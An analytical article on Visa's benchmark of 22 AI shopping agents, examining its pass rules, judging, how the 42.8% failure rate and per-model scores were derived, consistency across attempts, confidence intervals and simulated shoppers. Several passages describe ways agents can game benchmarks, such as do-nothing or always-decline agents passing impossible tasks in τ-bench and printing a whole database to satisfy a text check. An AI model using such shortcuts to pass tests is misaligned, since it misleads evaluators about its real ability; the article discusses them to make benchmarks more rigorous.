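A model can also do better than chance without asking questions. It could buy the television with the most features, assuming that it will cover whatever the customer needs. This strategy correctly picks C in the $900 version but fails when the customer can spend only $850, so scenarios with no suitable product are a useful check on it.

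A model that asks the customer no questions fails the discovery condition, even if it buys the right television. Two families can make the same request but need different televisions. A model that asks no questions cannot tell them apart, so it may please one and disappoint the other.

However, a model could still pass by luck. The two conditions cover what the model learned and what it decided, but not whether it based the decision on what it learned. Under the footnote's wording, a model would pass if it uncovered all four requirements, ignored them and bought C because it was the first search result. To catch this, Visa would also have had to examine the model's reasons or its comparison of the products, and the release mentions no such check.

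### Correct and incorrect refusals

Luck is a bigger problem when the right decision is to buy nothing. A larger catalogue makes a random purchase less likely to be correct, but it doesn't make declining any less likely to be correct by chance. Without the discovery condition, a model that always declined would pass every scenario with no suitable product, even if it never asked a question or looked at a television.

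Suppose, for illustration, that five of the 15 scenarios had no suitable product. A model that always declined would then pass 33.3% of its runs if judged on the decision alone. The worst model in Visa's test passed 28.9%, but it had to meet both conditions, so the comparison favors the model that always declines. Still, it shows how a useless strategy could get a respectable score.

This has happened in *τ-bench*, an established benchmark that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built to test how well AI agents deal with customers and follow a company's rules. As in Visa's test, an AI plays the customer. The agent has tools for looking up and changing records. At the end of the conversation, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in.

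Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent would look up the booking, check the fare rules and refuse, leaving the database unchanged. An agent that gives an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, so the program passes both agents.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that impossible requests made up 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6% of the retail tasks. Because doing nothing counted as a pass on these tasks, an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o, which completed 35%. The do-nothing agent could not have helped any customer whose request was possible.

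Zhu and colleagues treat this as a failure of "task validity", the principle that an agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. They found problems with task validity in seven of the ten widely used AI agent benchmarks they examined. In their checklist, they advise benchmark builders to make the correct final state complex enough that trivial actions are unlikely to produce it. That is hard to do for a refusal, because the correct final state is that nothing has changed.

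Under Visa's discovery condition, a model must draw out the customer's requirements before it can pass a scenario in which no product fits. A model that declines immediately therefore fails every run in which the customer has held something back, even when declining is correct. Models that always buy something fail the scenarios with no suitable product.

A model that always declined could still earn some credit if it first asked every relevant question. If five of the 15 scenarios had no suitable product, it could pass those five and would fail the other ten, for a score of 33.3%. Its refusals in those five would look the same as those of a model that had carefully compared the products. Separate pass rates for scenarios with and without a suitable product would distinguish the two models, but the release gives only combined rates.

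Zhu and colleagues found another shortcut in τ-bench. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the program only checked whether the agent's reply contained a certain piece of text from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database. A shopping model could try something similar in Visa's test by listing every feature a television might have and asking the customer which ones matter. This would be less of a cheat, because the customer's answers would be real information and the model would still have to choose one product. But a customer would soon tire of it, and it takes less understanding than working out which questions are worth asking.

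A run could also end without any decision, for instance if a model kept asking questions until it reached a limit. In a scenario with no suitable product, that result would look correct because the model bought nothing. In the footnote, Visa requires a "no-purchase decision", which suggests that a model has to decide against buying and can't pass by stalling. Visa does not say in the release how it treated unfinished runs.

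### Who or what judged the runs

The release does not specify whether people, an ordinary program or another AI model judged the runs. The two conditions call for different kinds of judgment, so Visa may have used more than one method.

The purchase decision is the easier one to mark. If the products are fixed, the people who build a scenario can list the acceptable ones in advance, or record that there are none. A program can then compare the model's final choice with the list. This requires no interpretation, though the result can still be wrong, for example if the list leaves out a television that meets every requirement.

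Discovery is harder to score because the evidence is in the conversation. A simple method would be to log the requirements that the simulated shopper reveals, but this could give a model credit for an answer it ignored. It could also miss a requirement that the model inferred. For example, if a customer says that the family films everything on a recent iPhone, a model may infer that Dolby Vision matters without being told the format's name.

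Another method is to have an AI model read the conversation and decide which requirements came out. It could recognize an inference like that one, but it could also make mistakes. Zhu and colleagues recommend that anyone using an AI judge publish evidence of its accuracy, its consistency and its agreement with human judges. They cite WebArena, a test of agents on websites, in which the correct answer to some tasks is "N/A". The AI judge accepted an empty reply to these tasks, so an agent that did nothing could pass them. An unreliable judge can allow this even when the written rule seems to exclude it.

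Human judges could also read the conversations, which would be laborious but feasible for 990 runs. They could at least check a sample of an AI judge's decisions.

Small errors in judging discovery can have a large effect because the rule is all-or-nothing. If a judge overlooks 2% of the requirements that models discovered, and these errors are independent, almost 10% of the runs that deserved to pass in a five-requirement scenario would fail. Wrongly crediting a model with a requirement it missed has less effect, because the run still passes only if the model found all the others and made the right decision.

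Some cases would be difficult for any judge. In the television scenario, the customer needs "gaming capabilities". A model might ask whether anyone in the family plays games and learn that a child has a PlayStation 5. A lenient judge could count the requirement as found at that point, while a stricter one could require the model to ask about the frame rate as well. Whether the conversation passes could depend on how precisely the scenario defines the requirement.

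## How the 42.8% failure rate was counted

Once every run has a pass or a fail, the failure rate is the number of failed runs divided by the number of all runs. Visa published percentages in its release and left out the counts, but its description of the test is enough to recover them:

22 models × 15 scenarios × 3 attempts = 990 runs

Of the 990 runs, 566 passed (57.2%) and 424 failed (42.8%). No other whole number of passes rounds to 57.2%. All the run counts given here are calculated from percentages in this way, and they assume that Visa counted all 990 runs and dropped none for technical faults.

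Every model had the same number of runs, so the overall pass rate of 57.2% is also the unweighted average of the 22 models' pass rates. Each scenario had 66 runs, so the scenarios also had equal weight. A scenario that every model failed on every run would account for 6.7 of the 42.8 percentage points.

### Scores of individual models

Each model had 45 runs, so one run is worth 2.2 percentage points of its score. The table combines the best and worst scores in the release with the ones that Roberts matches to particular companies, which he rounds to whole percentages:

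| Place | Model | Pass rate | Runs passed (of 45) | Runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint first | Gemini 4 Argon | 82.2% | 37 | 8 |
| Joint first | Muse Wonder | 82.2% | 37 | 8 |
| Third | A Claude model | 76% | 34 | 11 |
| Sixth | An OpenAI model | 64% | 29 | 16 |
| Last | Not named | 28.9% | 13 | 32 |

Fortune garbled both winners' names, but the article's summary says that "Gemini and Muse agents" scored highest, which confirms that the second winner was Muse Wonder. Roberts does not say which versions of Claude and GPT came third and sixth, so these two scores can't be attributed to particular models. That matters because Anthropic and OpenAI each sell several models at different prices, and Visa may have tested more than one from each company, since its 22 models came from only 12 labs.

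The fourth and fifth models must have passed between 29 and 34 runs each. Subtracting the top six models' passes from the total of 566 leaves between 361 and 371 for the other 16 models, or 50% to 52% of their 720 runs.

### Fifteen scenarios, but 45 runs

Several reports left out the repeat attempts. Roberts writes of "15 separate shopping expeditions" by each agent, which is correct if an expedition means a scenario, but readers would naturally think each agent went shopping 15 times. EconoTimes' *Visa Finds Shopping Agents Complete Purchases in About 57% of Trials* (2026) explicitly says "Visa tested 22 agents 15 times each."

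The published scores would be impossible with 15 runs per model, because each pass would add 6.7 points. A score of 82.2% falls between 12 passes (80.0%) and 13 (86.7%), and the lowest score, 28.9%, falls between four (26.7%) and five (33.3%). Claude's 76% and the OpenAI model's 64% are also impossible.

Visa's reported overall pass rate of 57.2% also doesn't quite match 15 runs for each of 22 models, or 330 runs in total. 188 passes out of 330 would round to 57.0%, and 189 would round to 57.3%.

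Visa's figures are all consistent with 45 runs per model. Visa also gives average pass rates for four overlapping groups of five models, chosen by cost or by how many hidden requirements they uncovered. All four averages match a whole number of passes out of 225, the total for five models with 45 runs each. This is decent evidence that Visa counted three full attempts at every scenario for every model.

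### What the percentage is a share of

The 42.8% is the share of runs that failed, not the share of models. Visa set no overall pass mark for models, and every model passed some runs and failed others. The two winners each failed eight runs, and the worst model passed 13.

The 42.8% isn't a share of scenarios either. A model could pass a scenario on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a scenario has no single result to count. There were also only 15 scenarios, and 43% of 15 is about six and a half. Disrupts' *Visa benchmark finds AI agents fail 43% of shopping tasks* (2026) suggests otherwise in its headline, and its summary says that models "flunked nearly half of real-world buying scenarios". "Real-world" is also wrong, because another AI played the customer and nobody received any goods.

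Visa encouraged some of the looser wording. It wrote in its headline that "almost half" of test runs failed, and in the first line of its results it described the 57.2% that passed as "about half". The failure rate was close to three runs in seven. Leme used the correct unit in Veja, writing that the models failed in 42.8% of their attempts.

EconoTimes made a different mistake when it said that agents "completed purchases" in about 57% of trials. That figure is the pass rate. A pass can be a correct refusal to buy, and many failed trials ended in a purchase, so the pass rate doesn't measure how often agents bought something.

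### Three attempts at the same scenario

Visa also reports that models passed a scenario on all three attempts 34.2% of the time. This is a percentage of model-scenario pairs, each made up of one model's three runs at one scenario. About 113 of the 330 pairs (22 models × 15 scenarios) had three passes.

This number contains information that the pass rate leaves out. Two models could each try three scenarios three times and pass six of their nine runs, giving both a pass rate of 66.7%. One might pass all three attempts at two scenarios and fail every attempt at the third, while the other passes two of the three attempts at each scenario. A shop could use the first model for the two kinds of request it handles well, but the second would fail some customers on every kind of request.

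Researchers call this kind of measure pass^k (read "pass hat k"), where k is the number of attempts that all have to succeed. The name comes from τ-bench, the 2024 customer-service benchmark in which doing nothing could count as a pass. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to pick k attempts from the successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k attempts from all of them:

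pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

Visa's models had exactly three attempts, so for k = 3 the formula gives 1 if all three passed and 0 otherwise. The average over the 330 pairs is the 34.2% that Visa reported, although its release does not use the term.

Pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k, a common measure in programming tests that counts a task as passed if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run several attempts and keep the one that works, but is much less suitable for shopping, because a later success does little for a customer who has already received the wrong television.

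The 42.8% failure rate is the probability that one attempt fails when the model and the scenario are picked at random, which is what a single customer would want to know. The rate would have been 65.8% if Visa had counted a scenario as failed whenever any of the three attempts failed, and at most 31.2% if it had counted a scenario as passed whenever any attempt passed.

#### How concentrated the passes were

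The all-three rate (34.2%) would be expected to fall below the pass rate (57.2%), because the two are equal only if each model always gets the same result at the same scenario. If every run had a 57.2% chance of passing, independently of the others, three passes in a row would happen in 0.572³ = 18.7% of model-scenario pairs, or about 62 of the 330. The actual number was 113, which is between these two cases and somewhat closer to the independent one.

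So the passes were concentrated in certain pairs, partly because some models were better than others. If runs were independent, a model that passes 82.2% of them would pass all three attempts at about 56% of scenarios, and one that passes 28.9% would do so at about 2%. Averaging over strong and weak models gives a higher figure than 18.7%.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Even the widest spread between the 22 models that fits the scores Roberts and Visa published would raise the expected all-three rate to only about 24%. Some scenarios must also have been easier than others, either for all the models or for particular ones. The release has no pass rates by scenario, so it is impossible to tell whether, say, laptops were easier than televisions.

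#### How often a repeat went wrong

The 113 perfect pairs account for 339 passes. The other 227 passes, 40% of the total, came from pairs that also failed at least once. In those cases the model could pass the scenario but did not do so reliably.

Visa does not say how many pairs passed exactly once or twice, but the totals leave only a limited range. These are the two extremes:

| | Three passes | Two passes | One pass | No passes | Pairs with mixed results |
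|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest mixed pairs | 113 | 113 | 1 | 103 | 114 |
| Most mixed pairs | 113 | 10 | 207 | 0 | 217 |

Both rows add up to 330 pairs and 566 passes. The true figures are probably well inside the range. For the second row to be right, every model would have to pass every scenario at least once, and the worst model had only 13 passes for 15 scenarios. Still, at least 114 pairs, more than a third of the total, had both a pass and a failure.

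The release's statement that models asked to repeat a scenario they had already passed "often failed" is vague, but the same totals put the failure rate between 20% and 38%. This rate is the chance that, for a randomly chosen passing run, a random one of the same model's other two runs at that scenario failed. In a pair with two passes, each passing run has an even chance of being matched with the failure. In a pair with one pass, the passing run is always matched with a failure. Each mixed pair therefore adds one expected failure, so the rate is the number of mixed pairs divided by the 566 passing runs.

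"Often" is a fair word for something that happened at least one time in five. But a model that had passed a scenario once was still more likely to pass it again than the overall pass rate would suggest.

The two winning models each failed eight of their 45 runs, for a pass rate of 82.2%. If a model's failures were concentrated in as few scenarios as possible, it passed all three attempts at 12 of the 15 scenarios. If each failure was in a different scenario, it passed all three attempts at only seven, fewer than half.

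Mixed results may not be entirely due to the model. If the simulated shopper's answers or the judging varied between attempts, that would also lower the all-three rate. Visa could have separated these causes by replaying the same shopper answers in each attempt, but that is hard to do when each answer depends on the model's question.

### Failed runs that ended in a purchase

According to Visa, 54% of the 424 failed runs ended with the model buying something, which is about 229 runs. Visa rounded the percentage to a whole number, so the exact count could be anywhere from 227 to 231.

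The 229 failures include any lucky guesses, so the number of products a customer would have wanted to return is 229 or fewer.

The failed purchases make up 23% of all 990 runs. This is arguably the more useful number for a customer or a bank, because a purchase that goes wrong means losing money or at least making a trip to return the item, while a model that gives up mostly wastes time.

The remaining failures, about 195 or nearly half of the total, were more cautious and ended without a purchase. Visa's heading for the result, "Buyer beware", draws attention to the failures that did end in one.

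The 566 passes included at most 566 purchases, and fewer if some scenarios had no suitable product. Adding the 229 failed purchases gives at most 795 purchases in the whole test, so at least 29% of all purchases came in failed runs. That share rises with the number of correct refusals among the passes, and would be 33% if there were 100, for example.

### The different figures from Taiwan

Visa's Taiwanese announcement gives the failure rate as 43.4% instead of 42.8%. Most of the other results, as 蘇 reports them, are slightly lower than in the American release, although the test had the same design. SETN, a Taiwanese news site, also printed 43.4% in its headline that afternoon, so the figure wasn't one reporter's typing error.

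Here are the two sets of results, with the number of runs or pairs that each percentage implies. Where the Taiwanese announcement gave only a whole percentage, several counts are possible.

| Result | United States, 5 November | Taiwan, 12 November |
|---|---|---|
| Runs passed | 57.2% (566) | 56.6% (560) |
| Runs failed | 42.8% (424) | 43.4% (430) |
| Pairs with three passes | 34.2% (113) | 33% (108–110) |
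| Failed runs that ended in a purchase | 54% (227–231) | 53% (226–230) |
| Best score | 82.2% (37 of 45) | 82.2% (37 of 45) |
| Worst score | 28.9% (13 of 45) | 28.9% (13 of 45) |
| Five models that uncovered the most | 70.2% (158 of 225) | 68% (152–154) |
| Five models that uncovered the least | 44.4% (100 of 225) | 44.4% (100) |
| Five most expensive models | 67.1% (151 of 225) | 65% (146–147) |
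| Five cheapest models | 50.2% (113 of 225) | 50% (112–113) |

Rounding can't explain the difference between the 42.8% failure rate and the 43.4% in the Taiwanese figures. The first rate means 424 failed runs and the second means 430. That is a net difference of six, so more than six runs may have changed if some went from failure to success.

The group averages suggest where the change was. The five most expensive models have four or five fewer passes in the Taiwanese figures, and the five that uncovered the most requirements have four to six fewer. The figures for the cheapest models and those that uncovered the fewest requirements changed little or not at all. If the groups contained the same models both times, this pattern would fit a different result for one or a few expensive models that were good at discovery. One of the two winners could even have been among them, since the American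 release says that the best "models" passed 82.2%, while the Chinese wording could refer to one model or two. But the groups may have changed, for instance if Visa recalculated the models' costs, and the comparison would then be much less informative.

The six extra failures were probably not mainly bad purchases. If 229 failed runs ended in a purchase in both counts, the share would fall from 54% of 424 failures to 53% of 430. Allowing for rounding, at most three of the six could be additional purchases. Visa might have re-marked some runs in which a model declined to buy, or repeated some that had broken off early, but both explanations are guesses.

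It is also unclear which set of figures is newer. The Taiwanese announcement's later date suggests a correction, and Visa may have found errors after the launch. But a regional office could just as easily have translated an older draft of the release, which might explain why several of the Taiwanese figures are whole percentages. That draft would have to date from before 5 November, because the American figures were in circulation by then. Roberts quotes 67% for the most expensive models, where the Taiwanese announcement has 65%.

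Neither announcement mentions a revision or explains the six runs. For now, 42.8% is the better figure to cite because it comes from Visa's own release and is part of a more precise set of results. Both figures round to 43%, so the choice makes little difference for most purposes.

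## What the failure rate does and does not measure

The 42.8% failure rate is an average over the 22 models that Visa selected, and customers don't pick a model at random. The two winners failed 17.8% of their runs, while the worst model failed 71.1%. A different selection would have produced a different average, even if each model had performed the same. A model's own score is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on it, though that score is also open to several objections.

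### Strict marking

Under the pass rule, a model fails if it buys a television without finding out everything the customer needs, even if the television is suitable. Some customers would have been happy with such a purchase, so the failure rate overstates how often the outcome was bad.

The published totals show how large the overstatement could be, at least for purchases. About 229 failed runs ended in a purchase. If all 229 products had suited the customer and Visa had judged only the product, 795 of the 990 runs would have passed, for a failure rate of 19.7%. That is unlikely, because Visa says some of these products did not meet the customer's requirements. The rate could be lower still if correct refusals that failed for incomplete discovery were treated as passes, but the release gives no way to count them.

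People can also disagree with a strict rule about what counts as success. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench and then asked them how the agent had done. The participants said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program had marked as failures. They also said it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the conversations the program had marked as successes. Visa's rule is different, so people could disagree with it much less. A customer's verdict straight after the conversation isn't a perfect standard either, since the family may not discover the problem with its videos until the television arrives.

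The best defence of the strict rule is that a model that never checked the price limit with the customer has no basis for treating an $880 television as acceptable. This argument is strong when the model spends the money without further confirmation, but weaker when the customer approves the order, because a customer who sees the $880 price can still say no.

### Discovery and success

In the American figures, the five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, the middle 12 passed 57.0% (308 of 540), and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. The gap between the top and bottom groups is slightly smaller in the Taiwanese figures.

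It is tempting to conclude that asking better questions leads to better purchases. However, a run can pass only if the model discovers every requirement, so the rule itself creates some of the gap. The pass rate is the product of two shares:

pass rate = share of runs with full discovery × share of those runs with the right decision

Suppose every model made the right decision in 85% of the runs in which it had discovered all of the customer's needs. The top group would then have to discover them all in about 83% of its runs to reach its published score, and the bottom group in about 52%. The two groups would be equally good at choosing a television once they knew what the customer needed, and the whole gap of 26 percentage points would come from how often they discovered all of those needs.

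Some of the gap would probably remain if Visa judged only the decision, because a model that is never told the customer wants HDR10+ can easily buy a television without it. But the link between asking questions and buying the right product can be weak. In EComAgentBench, by Du and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 rarely questioned the customer and still scored ten points higher than gpt-5.4, which asked questions in every task. Most requirements in that benchmark did not depend on questions, so asking them mattered less than in Visa's test.

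Visa could settle the matter by publishing each group's share of right decisions, whether or not the models uncovered the requirements. Until then, its statement that models better at uncovering requirements "tended to pass more often" is correct but partly true by definition.

### Cost and success

In the American totals, the five most expensive models passed 67.1% of their runs, the 12 in between passed 55.9%, and the five cheapest passed 50.2%. The gap between the most expensive and cheapest groups is slightly smaller in the Taiwanese figures.

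Visa ranked the models by average cost per run, which depends on how much work a model does as well as on its prices. A model that asks six questions and compares 20 televisions costs more to run than one that buys the first plausible set, even if their developers charge the same rates. Thoroughness could therefore raise both the cost and the pass rate. Expensive models also tend to be the newest and most capable, and Roberts attributes the best scores to "more cutting edge" models. In either case, paying more for a given model wouldn't necessarily improve its shopping.

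The groups are also small enough for one or two models to change a group's pass rate a lot. The worst model passed 13 runs. If it was among the five cheapest, the other four passed 100 of their 180 runs, or 55.6%, almost exactly the rate of the middle 12. If both winners were among the five most expensive, the other three passed only 57.0% of their runs. The release does not list which models were in each group.

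A better test of the effect of spending is to vary how much work the same model does. Du and colleagues approximated this by taking completed runs of up to 100 steps and ignoring everything after the 50th tool call. This lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.0 points for Kimi K2.6. Calls 76 to 100 added only 0.57 points on average across the seven models. The extra work therefore helped a little, and the last part of it helped least. The comparison is imperfect because a model that knew it had only 50 calls might have chosen a product sooner.

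### Simulated shoppers and real customers

An AI played the customer in Visa's test, so a model may do better or worse with a human customer.

In the τ-bench experiment by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, an agent based on GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers. The researchers then replaced the people with 31 AI simulators. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers tended to give more details at once and to push back less when something went wrong. They also wrote longer messages. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages as a customer were short, compared with 29% of people's.

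If Visa's simulated shopper had the same habits, its pass rates would be too high for real customers. But the shopper withholds information by design, which counteracts the most important of these habits. It may withhold too much, since a person who knows that the family's videos are in HDR10+ might well mention it in the first message. The pass rates could therefore be either too high or too low for real customers.

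The gap between results with simulated and human customers can also vary with the difficulty of the task. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and gave each four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had already run each task five times with an AI customer to grade its difficulty. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had failed all five times, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks that had succeeded three times out of five. Across all difficulty levels, the gap averaged 15.1 percentage points.

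Some of that gap would exist even with a perfect simulator, because five attempts measure difficulty only roughly. A task that fails five times in a row may still have a fair chance of succeeding on the sixth.

The choice of AI customer also affects the results. Seshadri and colleagues ran the same GPT-4o agent on all 115 retail tasks with different AI models playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A different simulated shopper could plausibly have changed Visa's overall failure rate by as much. The study used only one agent in these comparisons, so it doesn't show whether the ranking of models would also change.

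Simulated customers do have one advantage for comparing models, because they make fewer mistakes than people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with AI customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with AI customers. A person playing Visa's television buyer might forget the return window or give the wrong budget, and the model would then fail because of the customer's mistake.

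#### Patience and buying

Real customers can also lose interest. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which led to a payment. Chen gave a simulator the start of each sampled conversation and compared its next message with the customer's real one. Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested did not solve the problem, because it then played customers who went on to buy as too reluctant.

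Those customers were hearing a sales pitch, whereas Visa's customers had asked for help and so would have less reason to resist. But a real shopper might give up after the eighth question about a television. If the simulated shopper were more patient, a model could complete its discovery by asking far more questions than most people would answer. Yang and colleagues similarly say that their own simulated shoppers in RealWorldShop may not capture hesitation or impulsive decisions.

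In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), 40 people each completed two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. AI "digital twins" based on the participants' survey answers and behaviour then repeated the tasks. The twins matched the people closely on whether to buy, with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement, but all of the people bought something, so a twin that always bought would have matched them perfectly.

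The twins chose the same product as their human counterparts in only 1.3% of cases. This is less worrying for Visa's test, because the scenario fixes the customer's requirements and the simulated shopper doesn't have to choose a product. The difference in how much they wrote is more relevant. The twins sent Rufus an average of 218 characters per session, compared with 120 for people, so the assistant again had more text to work with.

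#### Checking the simulator

Visa could have compared its simulated shopper with real people before the test, but the release mentions no such check. Existing checks can also miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applied three published sets of checks to a simulator deliberately spoiled in ten ways, for example by removing the user's constraints or telling it to approve broken work. The sets caught six, five and six of the ten faults. The tasks involved making things such as web apps and documents, not shopping.

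All three sets missed a simulated user that favoured one agent over the others. That would be among the most damaging faults in a ranking of 22 models, so it would help to know which AI played Visa's customers, especially if it came from a lab whose models were also in the test.

### No human score for comparison

Without a human score on Visa's scenarios, it is hard to tell how much of the 42.8% failure rate is due to weak models and how much to a difficult test. A human sales assistant might also miss one of five unstated requirements. The human experts in WebShop failed 41% of their tasks, even though the customers had written down everything they wanted.

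Neither the release nor Roberts's article gives a human pass rate. Visa may be able to collect one because it is letting the public try the benchmark, but the two sources describe the public version differently. Visa invites people to attempt the benchmark themselves, which suggests that they take the model's place, while Roberts writes that the site lets consumers interact with the agents. If visitors only play the customer, their sessions could help check the simulated shopper but would not show how well a person does the model's job.

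Scores from curious visitors would be a rough guide at best, because people who have read about the test know that the customer is holding something back and may have watched a replay of the same scenario. It would be fairer to recruit experienced sales staff and give them the same instructions, products and simulated customers as the models. The current results can be used to compare models with each other, but they don't show that AI models are worse at this job than people.

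### Fifteen scenarios and 45 runs

The two winners each passed 37 of 45 runs. If those runs are a random sample of the shopping tasks that a model might face, the usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson formula works well for small samples:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

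Here p is the observed pass rate (0.822), n is the number of runs (45) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The resulting interval is roughly 69% to 91%.

This treats all 45 runs as independent, but each scenario appears three times. A model that finds a scenario easy is likely to pass it repeatedly, so the second and third attempts add less information than new scenarios would. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 2r, where r is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario. Visa's published totals imply a correlation between about 0.1 and 0.5 across all model-scenario pairs. Here is how these values would affect a winner's interval:

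| Correlation between attempts | Equivalent number of independent runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 69% to 91% |
| 0.1 | 37.5 | 67% to 91% |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 62% to 93% |

The ranking near the top is therefore uncertain. The Claude model in third place passed 34 runs, three fewer than the winners. If all runs were independent, two models with the same true pass rate of 79% would finish at least three runs apart about half the time. Both models faced the same scenarios, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but even if differences between scenarios accounted for half of the variation, a gap this large would still appear by chance more than a third of the time.

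The eight-run gap between first and sixth place is better evidence of a difference, though still borderline. The 24-run gap between first and last is far too large to be luck. So the test can separate strong models from weak ones, but it can't reliably rank the leaders. The top score also likely overstates that model's ability a little, because finishing first among 22 models usually takes some luck as well as skill.

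The overall failure rate comes from 990 runs, but it is less certain than 990 independent runs would make it, because all 22 models attempted the same 15 scenarios. An unusually hard set would have raised the failure rate for all of them. Independent runs would give a margin of error of about 3 points either way. If the average pass rate varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is only an assumption, the choice of scenarios alone would give a margin of about 11 points. The decimal place in 42.8% therefore means very little for shopping in general, and the 0.6-point difference from the figure that 蘇 reports from Taiwan is far smaller than the 11-point margin.

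A margin of error doesn't cover products that Visa didn't test. A model might do much worse with clothes than with the three types of electrical goods that Roberts names, or much better with a repeat order of printer ink. Visa plans to add other scenarios and product categories.

### Visa's interest in the result

The analyst firm 451 Research, in a report hosted on a Visa website, describes Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect product as a strategic effort to become a basic infrastructure provider for agentic commerce. The product is meant to work with many protocols and payment providers. A reader might therefore reasonably suspect Visa of designing the test to make AI shopping look unreliable and Visa's help look necessary.

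Visa's commercial incentives are mixed. Alarming results could increase demand for a trusted intermediary, but they could also discourage the purchases that Visa hopes to process. Secure payments also cannot fix the failures in the benchmark. Since Visa wants to handle payments for many different agents, it has no obvious reason to favour one lab's model over another's.

Publishing replays is the best answer to the suspicion, because outsiders can watch a run and judge whether the model deserved to fail. They could spot an unreasonable customer or a careless marking decision. Replays are less useful for checking the totals unless Visa has published all 990 runs, and the release mentions only "replays of AI attempts". Replays also cannot show whether Visa chose its models and scenarios fairly. An outside group would need to run the benchmark itself, preferably with new scenarios, since developers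 can now study the published ones. The release says Visa has shared the benchmark with model providers for feedback, but not whether they saw the scenarios before the test.

Visa's interpretation is more cautious than its headline. The company says the results do not show that agents are unready for commerce. It calls the agents' capabilities promising and names consistency and reliability as the remaining challenges. Birwadker was blunter with Fortune, saying, "We're not there yet from a trust or technology perspective," but he expected consumers to be able to trust agents and delegate to them soon.

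These statements are compatible if "ready" means ready to help a customer who makes the final decision, and "there" means ready to shop alone. Visa doesn't define readiness, and a definition can't be derived from the pass rate. Even the winners failed more than one run in six. That failure rate may be tolerable when the customer reviews the choice before paying, but it is high when nobody does.
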